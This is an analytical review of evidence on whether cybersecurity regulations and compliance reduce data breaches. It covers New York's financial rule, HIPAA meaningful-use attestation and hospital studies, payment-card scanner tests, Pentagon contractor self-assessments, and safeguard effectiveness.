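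Testing several rules makes a chance finding more likely. If none of the four had any effect, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one would appear to reduce breaches at the usual 5% significance threshold. The New York result is therefore only suggestive, and would be stronger if someone had repeated the test with other data.

The three results that showed no effect could mean that the rules led companies to install few new safeguards, or that the safeguards didn't prevent breaches. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, a study of Israeli companies by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, makes it unlikely that ordinary safeguards are useless. It used a compulsory government survey from 2020 and 2021. At first it found that companies with more safeguards had more incidents, because companies often buy protection after an attack and attractive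 targets buy more of it.

To get around this problem, Gandal and colleagues used the companies' answers about a government security guide issued in 2017. Of the 993 companies that knew about the guide, 384 said they had implemented it fully. These companies had an average of 15.8 of the 20 safeguards in the survey, compared with 14.7 at the others, and 42% had dealt with an attack in the past year, successful or not, compared with 49% of the others. Assuming that recent attacks had not led companies to implement the guide, they estimated that adopting six basic measures, including two-factor authentication and regular updates, cuts the riskiest companies' chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

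That estimate is probably too large. It assumes that implementing the guide reduces incidents only through the safeguards in the survey, but a company that works through a guide of more than 140 pages is probably careful in other ways too. The survey also left out health care and finance, which other Israeli agencies regulate. Still, the result suggests that a rule will reduce incidents if it leads companies to install more protection. The effect might be hard to see, though, because companies that said they had implemented the whole guide had only about one more safeguard than the others. If a law changes behaviour by that little, the yearly variation in breach reports could easily hide its effect.

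#### What New York did differently

All four policies encouraged companies to run security programmes and threatened civil penalties, so these shared features can't explain why only one seemed to work. Grindal suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties might explain it.

New York's regulation took effect on 1 March 2017. Like HIPAA, it requires each firm to assess its own risks and design a security programme to fit them (Fortune, 2017). But it also has what lawyers at Hogan Lovells call "prescriptive cybersecurity requirements" (Dissent, 2020), so a firm has less room to decide that a safeguard isn't reasonable for it.

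Firms must also certify every year that they comply, which HIPAA does not require. To certify, somebody at the firm has to check whether the documents exist, but the certification could still be symbolic if that person checks nothing else.

The regulation applies to a narrower group than HIPAA does. The department oversees more than 3,000 institutions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally*, while HIPAA covers hundreds of thousands. A regulator can keep track of 3,000 firms much more easily. Banks and insurers are also more alike than the organisations under HIPAA, and similarity among regulated firms is one of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for prescriptive rules to work.

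Fines are a less likely explanation, because in February 2020, nearly three years after the regulation took effect, the Hogan Lovells lawyers still described its enforcement as imminent. But the department has a stronger threat, since many of these firms need its permission to do business, including the state banks it charters and the foreign banks it licenses. In 2018, after a breach at the credit reporting agency Equifax exposed the data of 143 million people, the department extended the regulation to such agencies and gave itself the power to bar violators from serving New Yorkers, according to *In Wake of Equifax Data Breach, Credit Reporting Agencies Made Subject* (Dissent, 2018). For a firm that could be barred, F in the deterrence formula is the value of its whole business in New York, so even a small chance of losing it could justify an expensive safeguard. OCR has no comparable power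 over hospitals.

The timing raises a doubt about all of these explanations. Fortune reported that firms had at least a year and a half to comply, so part of the fall came before they had to meet every requirement. Firms may have started early, since the first proposal, in September 2016, alarmed the industry (Kosseff, *New York's Financial Cybersecurity Regulation*, 2017). But any improvement before March 2017 would make the fall after that date look smaller. Something else that happened to New York's financial firms in 2017 could also have caused the fall.

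Among about 3,000 firms, 27 fewer breaches a year means each firm's annual chance of a breach fell by about 0.9 percentage points. In the earlier hospital example, a breach cost the hospital and its patients $14 million. If a breach at a financial firm does as much harm, the reduction is worth about $126,000 per firm per year. That would justify a modest security programme, but not an expensive one at a small firm. Grindal doesn't think the effect would carry over to every setting, or that such rules are enough to deal with identity theft and fraud.

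### Rules that overlap

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 led to the Safeguards Rule and similar guidelines for financial firms, which, like HIPAA, require firms to assess their risks and maintain a security programme. In his doctoral dissertation at Old Dominion University, *A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules*, Dinerman (2024) used difference-in-differences to compare publicly traded financial companies with companies in unregulated industries between 2005 and 2020. He found statistically significant differences in both the likelihood and the severity of breaches, which he takes as support for regulation, with some caveats.

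The banking guidelines took effect in 2001 and the Safeguards Rule in 2003, so data starting in 2005 don't cover any period before the original rules. The comparison can show that financial companies fared differently from others while the rules were in force, but banks also differ from retailers and manufacturers in their budgets, their supervision and the attacks they face. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the rules than one that starts before they took effect.

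Thaw tried to find out whether management-based rules work better alongside breach-notification laws. By the late 2000s, health care and financial organisations were under both federal security rules and state notification laws, while most other companies were under only the state laws. He used 2,107 US breaches from 2000 to 2010, 810 of them in health care and finance, from a database that volunteers helped to compile.

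Breach reports rose until about the summer of 2008, as state reporting laws took effect and companies learned about them. Thaw assumed that everyone who had to report was doing so from then on, and fitted a straight line to each group's monthly breaches up to the end of 2010. The number of breaches per month fell by 0.15 each month in health care and finance and by 0.59 in other industries, almost four times as fast.

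He concludes that the federal rules worked, even though the group covered by both federal and state rules improved more slowly than the group covered by state laws alone. He argues that if both groups had the same incentives and resources, and no one can prevent every breach, the slower group must have started closer to the limit of what can be prevented. On this reasoning, the combination of federal and state rules may be "as much as four times more effective" than the state laws alone.

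Slower improvement in the regulated group is weak evidence that the federal rules worked, because we would also see it if those rules had produced only paperwork and hospitals were ignoring the new state laws. Under this reasoning, slower improvement could never count against the federal rules, and no improvement at all would be the strongest evidence for them. The data are close to that case, since the fall in health care and finance is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

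The monthly number of breaches is more informative than the slopes. Thaw's fitted lines imply roughly 14 breaches a month in health care and finance and 27 elsewhere in mid-2008, and about 10 in each group by the end of 2010. Health care and finance are a much smaller part of the economy than all other sectors combined, so equal numbers of breaches hardly suggest that they were four times safer. They may attract more attacks, but Thaw had no data on attacks or on the number of organisations in each group. He acknowledges that choosing a slightly different date for full reporting changes the ratio of the slopes, though he says the slope for health care and finance was always shallower.

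His interviews with nine chief information security officers in 2008 and 2009 are better evidence of how the two kinds of rule affect work inside a company. The federal rules gave technical staff more influence, because managers couldn't judge what was "reasonable" without them. But the same vagueness made it hard for security officers to argue for more money, since they couldn't point to a specific requirement. One officer found the Federal Trade Commission's case against the owner of TJ Maxx useful because it described practices to avoid.

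Five of the nine interviewees brought up breach-notification laws without being asked. A security officer at a large health care organisation said that the laws had led it to encrypt 40,000 laptops in a very short time, which probably did more for patients than most risk analyses. But another said that before the laws, his team had been building up its ability to stop increasingly sophisticated attacks on its network. Then the money went to encryption, on the principle "If it moves, encrypt it," with little thought about whether anyone used the data.

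This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when a rule rewards one task that managers can easily measure, although the measured task here was a real safeguard and not a document. A sample of nine officers at large organisations can't show how common it was. In health care, theft was still the main cause of large breaches reported in 2010, so a team that concentrated on laptops addressed the biggest reported problem, but it may have been less ready for the hacking that followed.

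## Studies of individual hospitals: does declared compliance go with fewer breaches?

The before-and-after studies treat all the organisations under a rule alike, although OCR's audits found that most of them hadn't done an adequate risk analysis. Researchers can address the question more directly by comparing individual hospitals to see whether those that comply, or say they do, have fewer breaches. Most of this research uses an annual survey of the technology each hospital has installed, run by the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS), a trade association. The researchers match each hospital's survey data with lists of breaches that became public.

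### Compliance at mature and immature hospitals

A hospital may avoid breaches because it complies, or lose confidence in its compliance because it has had a breach. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, estimated both effects together for 243 hospitals, separating those with mature security operations from the rest. At mature hospitals, breaches hurt compliance, but compliance made no difference to actual security. At the others, compliance significantly improved security, and breaches had no effect on compliance.

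This is roughly what we'd expect if a mandate works by making hospitals learn about their own risks, since mature hospitals have less left to learn. The consultancy Kroll, whose survey with HIMSS supplied the data, drew a different lesson, and its *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* (2014) advises hospitals to go beyond a "check the boxes" approach. That is reasonable advice for mature hospitals, but compliance helped the immature ones.

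The study's main weakness is that it measured *perceived* compliance, meaning the hospitals' own opinion of how well they complied. OCR's auditors found that many organisations misjudged this badly. Security staff at mature hospitals probably know more about what a breach revealed, which could explain why breaches lowered perceived compliance only at mature hospitals.

In a 2014 paper, Kwon and Johnson asked whether it matters when a hospital invests in security. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary*, they used data on 2,386 health care organisations from 2005 to 2009. They analysed it with a Cox model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance that an organisation with no failure so far will have one next. Hospitals that invested before any failure had fewer breaches than those that invested in response to one. Johnson explains in *How Far Does Prevention Go When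 Securing Health Care Data?* that the early investments were also more cost-effective. But outside pressure weakened the benefit, so voluntary investments did more good than involuntary ones.

That last result is awkward for supporters of mandates, though it shows only that forced investment does less than voluntary investment, not that it is useless. The difference may also reflect the kind of hospital that needs forcing. If managers buy an intrusion detector only because a regulator insists, they may not hire anyone to read its alerts, and they might not have done so under any rule. Hospitals that invest after a breach also differ from the rest, since the breach has already shown that their defences were weak. A regulator needs to know whether a reluctant hospital is safer with the mandate than without it, and comparing reluctant hospitals with willing ones doesn't answer that.

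### Attesting to "meaningful use"

HITECH paid hospitals to adopt electronic records if they made "meaningful use" of them. To collect the money, a hospital had to *attest*, or formally state, that it met a list of conditions, including the security risk analysis that HIPAA already required. Hospitals therefore had a direct financial reason to do an analysis that OCR rarely penalised them for lacking.

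Attesting didn't commit a hospital to having no breaches. *EHR security breach does not constitute false Meaningful Use attestation* (McNeil, 2016) describes how Vicki Sheldon sued the Ohio hospital group Kettering Health System after it notified her of breaches, arguing that its attestation must have been false. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case because individual breaches don't necessarily make an attestation false.

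Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, paired hospitals that attested to Stage 1, the programme's first set of requirements, with similar hospitals that hadn't, and compared how their breaches changed. The effect depended on the kind of breach:

- External breaches fell in the short term, with no further improvement the following year.
- Accidental breaches by insiders rose at first and fell in the long run.
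- Malicious breaches by insiders showed no link with attestation.

A hospital that found and fixed its most obvious weaknesses would improve once and then stop improving. External breaches in these years were more often thefts than hacks. Choi and Johnson (2017), in *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?*, counted 62 thefts and 23 hacking incidents among 264 breaches at US hospitals from 2011 to 2015. A hospital that encrypted its laptops while preparing to attest would have had fewer reportable thefts immediately, but little further improvement the next year.

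The comparison group may also have caught up. In Choi and Johnson's sample, the share of hospitals that were meaningful users rose from 13% in 2011 to 94% by 2014. Many hospitals that hadn't attested one year would have done so the next, and the gap between the groups would then stop growing even if attestation kept working. The long-run effect is also hard to measure because so few hospitals never attested.

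Kim and Kwon (2019), *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches*, found that adopting electronic records, which the programme was paying for, roughly tripled a hospital's risk of a breach, mostly through accidents. Pursuing meaningful use, as distinct from attesting to it, had no significant effect on breaches overall but raised the risk of accidental ones about 1.8 times. Both effects were larger at bigger hospitals.

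The rise in accidental breaches therefore appears in both papers, but Kwon is an author of both, so the second is only partly independent confirmation. Staff learning a new system may open or send the wrong record more often. The system may also record who opened what, so the hospital notices mistakes it used to miss. Either way, HITECH paid hospitals to take on a new risk while requiring them to analyse their risks. A hospital could benefit from the analysis and still have more breaches than when its records were on paper.

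### Owning security tools and using them

Symbolic compliance is hard to observe because a hospital that practises it has all the right documents and products. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tried to detect it statistically in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*. Their data cover 938 breaches and up to 5,882 hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013. For each hospital, they counted security tools such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, up to a maximum of ten.

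Hospitals with more tools had more breaches. Each additional tool went with about 40% higher odds of a breach at the start of the period, and the difference didn't shrink afterwards. Angst and colleagues suspected that hospitals were buying tools because they had been attacked, so they also compared each year's tools with later years' breaches, and each year's breaches with later years' tools. The results hardly changed.

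Angst and colleagues then used a model that sorts hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. In one group the risk was nearly flat after 2006, while in the other it climbed steeply. They call the hospitals with climbing risk *symbolic* adopters, meaning that they own the technology without building it into their daily work, and the others *substantive* adopters. The symbolic group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit or faith-based, to belong to smaller hospital chains, and to be slower to adopt new technology. Sociological theory had led them to expect all of this, but they had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters and found the opposite.

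This is the best-known evidence of symbolic adoption in hospital security, but it is weaker than it looks because nobody observed how any hospital used its tools. The model also defines the groups by their breaches, so it can't show that symbolic hospitals have more breaches.

Unless the model greatly overstates the total number of breaches, the symbolic group also can't contain much more than 5% of hospitals. In the model, the group's risk of a breach is 38 percentage points above the other group's by 2013, but only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. OCR's auditors found inadequate risk analyses at 86% of the covered entities they checked, so the symbolic group is too small to represent ordinary paper compliance.

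The claim that tools do less for symbolic adopters depends on comparing two estimates. The odds of a breach rose by about 6% a year for each additional tool in the symbolic group and by about 2% in the substantive group. Given the standard errors (roughly 3 and 1 points), the difference could easily be due to chance.

The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches also matters. When a hospital chain had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in the chain, reasoning that most chains share an index of patients. This gave them 515 breached hospitals between 2005 and 2010, while Kwon and Johnson found 234 in the same databases. It may also explain their strongest result, that for-profit hospitals had about 80 times the odds of being in the symbolic group. Choi and Johnson, who matched breaches to hospitals by name, found almost the reverse. For-profit hospitals made up 23% of their observations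 of hospitals that never had a breach, but only 6% of observations from before a breach and 11% from after one. One or two late breaches at a large for-profit chain could have produced the pattern that Angst and colleagues attribute to symbolic adoption.

#### Encryption

*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) examined a single safeguard in 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008, as the share using encryption software grew to 57%. About 1.9% of hospitals had a publicised breach in a given year. Hospitals with encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.65). The increase came from lost equipment and insider fraud, with no clear change in thefts.

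Much of the raw association came from differences between hospitals that buy encryption and those that don't. Before Miller and Tucker controlled for hospital characteristics, the gap was 1.2 points. Controlling for size, staffing and finances cut it to 0.6, and also controlling for other computer systems cut it to 0.4. Unmeasured characteristics might account for the rest.

To deal with this, they used the fact that some state breach-notification laws exempted encrypted data and others didn't. The exemption gave hospitals a reason to encrypt that had nothing to do with how attractive their data was to thieves. Encryption was still associated with more breaches. They suggest that staff may take less care of a laptop they believe is protected, but say this is speculative.

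A hospital can encrypt a laptop and still leave its data exposed. In August 2006 a thief took a laptop with data on 28,400 patients from a nurse's car at Troy Beaumont Hospital in Detroit. The nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

The finding seems to contradict the fall in thefts on the breach portal after 2009, which the exemption for encrypted data probably helped cause. I think the main difference is what "encryption" means in each case. The HIMSS survey asked only whether a hospital was using encryption, not how many devices it had encrypted or whether the software protected stored files or only messages. The exemption applies only if the hospital had encrypted the particular laptop that went missing. Miller and Tucker's result is therefore good evidence that a hospital's statement that it uses encryption doesn't mean much, but it doesn't show much about what happens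 when a hospital encrypts everything.

### Joining a health information exchange

A *health information exchange* is a network through which unaffiliated hospitals share patient records. It ought to make breaches more likely, because each member depends on the security of the others. In 2016 a Massachusetts health centre learned that an employee had used one without authorisation, exposing information about roughly 140 of the centre's own patients and around 4,000 others.

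Yet a study of more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015, published in *MIS Quarterly*, found that hospitals became 35% less likely to have a breach after joining an exchange. They also installed more security software. According to *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, a summary from Temple University's Fox School of Business, the effect was stronger in states that had passed laws on exchange security and at hospitals with more complex clinical systems. If a hospital starts with a 2% yearly chance of a breach, a 35% cut brings it to 1.3%. At the earlier example's total cost of $14 million per breach, that is worth about $98,000 a year.

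The explanation in the draft version (Zhang, Pang and Wattal, 2019) is that exchanges regulate their members by contract. One agreement requires members to follow the exchange's own security policies and standards. Another lets the exchange expel a hospital that has a breach and doesn't promptly fix it or prevent similar ones. Exchanges also run training and promote particular controls, such as device locks and regular virus scans. These are still compliance-based rules, but they are more specific than "reasonable and appropriate", and the body that wrote them deals with the hospital all the time and can expel it. New York's financial regulator has similar advantages, and its rule was the only one of Grindal's four to be followed by a fall in breaches.

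The reliability of the 35% estimate is less clear. The draft, which used data to 2014, estimated a reduction of 7% overall and 30% for hospitals with strong security. Adding a year of data and changing the method shouldn't normally make an estimate five times as large. One of the methods also has a problem. To separate the effect of joining an exchange from differences between hospitals that join and those that don't, the researchers used the share of hospitals in the region that belonged to one. This is valid only if regional membership affects a hospital's breaches solely by making that hospital more likely to join. But Zhang and colleagues found that hospitals *outside* the exchange also had fewer breaches where regional membership was higher.

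They attribute that to knowledge spreading between hospitals, which is possible, but something else about those regions might have made all their hospitals safer. The published study's difference-in-differences comparison doesn't need this assumption, but it can't rule out that hospitals join when they are already improving their security.

### Which hospitals attest and which notice their breaches

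Larger hospitals find it easier to attest. A lawyer quoted in Relias Media's *Importance of security risk assessments rise with advent of electronic health records* said that big systems had the technical, legal and operational support to meet the requirements, while small or rural hospitals might find them burdensome. Larger hospitals also report more breaches. In Choi and Johnson's data, hospitals that were later breached averaged 470 beds and 40% were major teaching hospitals, compared with 250 beds and 9% for those never breached. Dolezel, Beauvais and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches*, similarly found that across 1,032 counties in 2022, breaches were more likely where hospitals had heavier workloads.

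A simple comparison would therefore make compliance look harmful, because the hospitals best able to comply are also the biggest targets. Kwon and Johnson removed most of this problem by matching hospitals by size. Matching by size doesn't remove differences in how good the managers are, which probably make compliance look more helpful than it is. A hospital with a careful security chief is likely to attest early and to have fewer laptops stolen, whatever the programme requires.

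Some breaches are never counted. In a 2019 HIMSS survey cited in *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, more than 80% of responding hospitals reported a significant security incident in the past year, while about 2% of hospitals in the studies above had a publicised breach. The two figures measure different things, since many incidents don't expose any records, but the gap leaves a lot of room for differences in what hospitals detect and disclose. Dolezel and colleagues mention an intruder who used a health care system for more than seven years before anyone noticed.

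Kwon and Johnson separate breaches by type, which helps here. A hospital will usually notice a missing laptop whether or not it has attested, so the fall in external breaches is more trustworthy than the changes in accidental ones, which may partly reflect better detection.

Given these biases, the studies conflict less than they seem to. Compliance appears to help hospitals that lack the basics, and attesting was followed by one improvement of the kind basic fixes would produce. Neither the number of tools a hospital has nor its yes-or-no answer on encryption predicts fewer breaches, probably because neither measures what staff do with the tools. The largest benefit came where an outside body set specific conditions and could expel members who broke them, although that estimate is also one of the least reliable.

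All of these studies of compliance and tools end by about 2015, before ransomware became common at hospitals. Miller and Tucker's data include only eight hacking cases in four years. Hacking now causes four-fifths of large breaches, so the studies are better evidence about lost laptops and careless staff than about the attacks hospitals face today.

### Whether security fixes slow down care

New security steps cost money, and they also take up doctors' and nurses' time, which can hurt patients in an emergency. After a breach, for example, a hospital may require longer passwords, add a second login check and log people out of idle computers sooner.

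Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) looked for such an effect in heart-attack care, where speed matters, at 3,025 hospitals between 2012 and 2016, of which 311 had a breach, according to the HIPAA Journal. Guidelines call for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within ten minutes of arrival. In the three years after a breach, patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for one, and the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points. That is up to 36 extra deaths per 10,000 patients, enough to undo about a year's progress in treating heart attacks.

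Choi and colleagues attribute this to the fixes, not the breaches. A stolen laptop doesn't slow down an emergency room, and the 2017 version of the study found no significant difference between large and small breaches, or between external and internal ones. Vanderbilt University's *Data breach fixes could impact patient care* (2019) reports that Johnson also argued that the length of the effect pointed to remediation. But he said the researchers couldn't tell exactly what had caused the change, or which security measures were responsible.

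The argument from timing is doubtful because Medicare's yearly death rates are averages over the previous three years, so one bad year raises the published figure for three years. The 2017 version gives enough detail to undo the averaging, if we assume death rates were normal before the breach.

| Years since the breach | Estimated rise in the three-year average (percentage points) | Implied rise in that year alone |
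|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

For example, the average one year after the breach rose by 0.34, so the three years it covers must total about 1.01. Subtracting the 0.25 from the year of the breach leaves 0.76. These figures are rough because each estimate has a wide margin of error, but the effect appears larger and shorter than in the published numbers. Choi and Johnson also thought the true effect probably lasted less than three years. A hospital that treats 200 heart attacks a year would have two or three extra deaths in all, which most people would consider worse than the theft of a few thousand records.

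A short-lived effect could mean that staff struggle with new procedures until they get used to them, or that the hospital was replacing its records system. Kim and Kwon found that adopting electronic records raises the risk of a breach, so one disruptive installation could cause both the breach and the slower care. The 2017 version controls for whether a hospital was a meaningful user, but not for when it changed its software. A breach might also slow care by diverting money. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2019) reports that hospitals spent 64% more a year on advertising after a breach, and some of that money might otherwise have gone to patient care.

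Medicare publishes death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Choi and Johnson argued that heart attacks should be the most sensitive to a breach, but they also say a preliminary analysis had already shown the correlation. This is another reason for caution, because choosing an outcome partly because it shows an effect makes a chance result more likely.

Later work found the opposite. *Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality* (Chen, Chou and Peng, 2025) used Florida patient records to compare hospitals that had a breach with similar ones that didn't.

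| | Choi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3,025 across the US | 12 in Florida |
| Years | 2012–2016 | 2013–2017 |
| Data | Yearly figures for each hospital | 1.3 million emergency admissions |
| Speed of care after a breach | Electrocardiogram up to 2.7 minutes later | Admission from the emergency department 34 minutes sooner |
| Heart-attack deaths after a breach | Up to 0.36 points higher within 30 days | 1 point lower before leaving hospital |

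Patients in the Florida study also had their main procedure 0.18 days sooner. Chen and colleagues think this is because the hospitals improved their information technology after the breach. Death rates among other patients didn't change.

The Florida study is less precise than its 1.3 million records suggest, because breaches happen to hospitals and only 12 hospitals are involved. A new manager or an expanded emergency department at one or two of them could produce the whole result. The confidence interval for heart-attack deaths runs from a fall of 2 points to a fall of 0.06 points, which only just excludes no effect. The national study is stronger because it has many more hospitals, but neither study is conclusive.

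Both could be right if new systems slow staff down for a year or two and help them afterwards, since the Florida gains are long-term. The national data don't confirm this. Four years after a breach, the estimated death rate was still slightly above normal, though the margin of error was wide enough to include a real improvement.

Johnson suggested testing whether clinicians can work with a new security measure before imposing it, and including a "break glass" option that lets them reach a record immediately in an emergency. A hospital can do both cheaply, without waiting for researchers to agree on the death rates.

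## Tests of certified systems and of single safeguards: do checklists ask for the right things, and are they checked?

The hospital studies relied mostly on what hospitals said about their own security. In card payments and defence contracting, outsiders have checked similar statements against the systems themselves.

### Online shops that passed with known flaws

Any business that takes payment cards must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card companies wrote. It is much more prescriptive than HIPAA. A small online shop shows that it complies by filling in a questionnaire and hiring a company to scan its website for weaknesses every quarter. An auditor may also have to visit, but only if the business handles more than about a million transactions a year.

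Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building an online shop with 35 security flaws. An outsider could detect 29 of them, and a shop has to fix 26 of those to pass. Remote scans cannot detect the remaining six of the 35, which concerned storage, such as keeping passwords unencrypted.

The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the card industry's approved list. They fixed only what each company required, had the site scanned again, and counted the flaws that remained once it passed.

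| Scanner | Approved | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| B | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| C and D | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| E | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| F | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Even the best scanner certified it with seven flaws that the shop should have had to fix, including two login forms that would let an attacker send commands to the database. Scanners C and D share a row because D uses C's scanning system, though it charges a sixth of the price.

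The scanning companies missed some flaws that are hard to find from outside. The shop's logs show that each company sent tens of thousands of requests, so they did make an effort, and four general-purpose website scanners did little better. The companies also didn't always require fixes for flaws they had found. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the card industry's guidelines, but only A and B required a fix. The shop chooses and pays its scanning company, so a strict company might lose customers, although the study didn't test whether that was the reason.

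Rahaman and colleagues also ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real websites that take card payments, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have failed them. That figure overstates the danger, because the most common flaw, at 63% of sites, was loading code from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered it, which takes an attacker some effort to exploit. If we add up all cases of the flaws that the researchers rated most severe, at most 28% of sites had one. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks require it, but couldn't confirm this.

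### Defence contractors who scored themselves

The US Department of Defense requires contractors that hold its sensitive information to meet 110 security requirements. Contractors score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and enter the result in a government database. Government assessors began checking some contractors in 2019. Of about 300 companies they had assessed, only 25% met all 110 requirements, an official said in Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*. He was worried because many of the roughly 20,000 companies in the database had given themselves very high scores.

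The comparison is loose, because a company that misses one requirement out of 110 counts as failing, and the 300 may not be typical. Two legal cases allow a direct comparison for a single company:

| Contractor | Its own score | Outside score | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | 104 | −142, from a consultant | $4.6 million |
| LOGZONE | 110 | −170, from government assessors | $507,144 |

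MORSECORP admitted the facts, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It learned its real score in July 2022 but didn't correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. LOGZONE's perfect score comes from the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The other details come from the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*, which notes that the company has not been found liable. Prosecutors pick the worst cases, so these gaps are probably much larger than average.

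Both companies settled under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors that lie to get paid and gives whistleblowers a share. MORSECORP's whistleblower received $851,000. The law makes a false score risky even if nobody has broken into the company's network. Apart from meaningful-use attestation, hospitals have rarely had to send the government a statement that prosecutors could use this way.

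The Pentagon created a certification programme in 2020 after its Inspector General found that contractors weren't consistently meeting the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Outside assessors were due to start checking many contractors on 10 November 2026, but the Trump administration suspended that phase in July. Critics said the programme cost small and medium-sized businesses too much, and more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to a Pentagon consultation supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). GAO had also warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).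 Self-assessments and the government's own checks continue for now.

Contractors have become less confident in their scores. In a May 2026 survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, the average score had risen from 33 to 51 in a year, but the share who were very or extremely confident in their score had fallen from 89% to 65%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). The prospect of an outside assessment in November may have made them check their claims more carefully.

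According to MeriTalk, 63% of the contractors in another study that had already had an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. That is much higher than the 25% in the government's checks, but nearly all of these companies had hired help to prepare. Private assessors might also be more lenient than government ones, as the card scanners were with the test shop. The Pentagon could test this by rechecking a random sample of the companies that passed.

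### Gaps that remain after perfect compliance

Even a strict assessor checks only what is in the standard. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed every line of a standard. They found 148 problems across the payment card standard, the tax agency's rules for protecting tax data, and one of the standards for the electricity grid. They then showed 49 of these, favouring the most serious, to four experts who worked with the standards.

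| Standard | Requirements | Problems found | Shown to experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The experts confirmed a problem if they had seen it in practice. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine problems and said that other grid standards made up for many of the gaps. He had helped write the grid standards, so he may have been inclined to defend them.

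Some requirements were out of date. The tax rules made staff change their passwords on a schedule, which encourages people to write them down near their desks, so an agency might have done better without the rule. Other requirements were vague, such as the grid standard's demand for some measures only "when feasible", a term it didn't define. The tax rules also left out the important step of checking that a backup was free of an intruder's software before restoring it.

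The most worrying problems gave organisations a reason to do less. Under the card standard, assessors make some extra checks only if the company has a particular safeguard, so a company that doesn't install it can't fail them. The grid regulator fines companies even for problems that they find and report themselves. The grid expert thought this discouraged them from looking, and wanted to drop these fines. HIPAA's penalty tiers can also discourage hospitals from looking for problems.

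Preparing for audits also takes time that staff could spend on security. New York City's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one tax-data audit.

Stevens and colleagues also tried to get the standards corrected. They contacted the tax agency nine times in three months and received only automated replies. The card industry's council changed the next version of its standard to cover a company's whole network, not just the part that holds card data. Specific requirements need a body like the council to keep them current.

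The study counted weaknesses in the text, not breaches, and didn't consider what organisations would do without a standard. Some organisations do more than a standard requires, adding their own measures to fill the gaps they see (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022, *Above and Beyond*).

### Which safeguards go with fewer incidents

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, collected 18 studies that linked security measures at real organisations to incidents, insurance claims or losses. Reducing the *attack surface* (the ways an outsider could try to get into a network, such as open connections and unused software) did best, followed by installing security updates quickly. One insurer found that companies running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

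The insurance broker Marsh compared several measures in one study. The figures below show how many times less likely organisations with each measure were to make a cyber insurance claim.

| Measure | Times less likely to claim |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems, for example by turning off what they don't need | 5.58 |
| Restricting administrator accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring computers for intruders | 2.23 |
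| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication ranked last of the 11 measures Marsh tested, but a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of a takeover by 99%. Both results could be right, because an intruder may need only one unprotected account. If a hospital has 1,000 accounts, each with a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year without multi-factor authentication, the chance of losing at least one is 63%. Cutting the risk by 99% on every account lowers that to 1%. If the hospital misses 50 accounts, the chance is about 6%, and probably higher in practice because intruders look for unprotected accounts.

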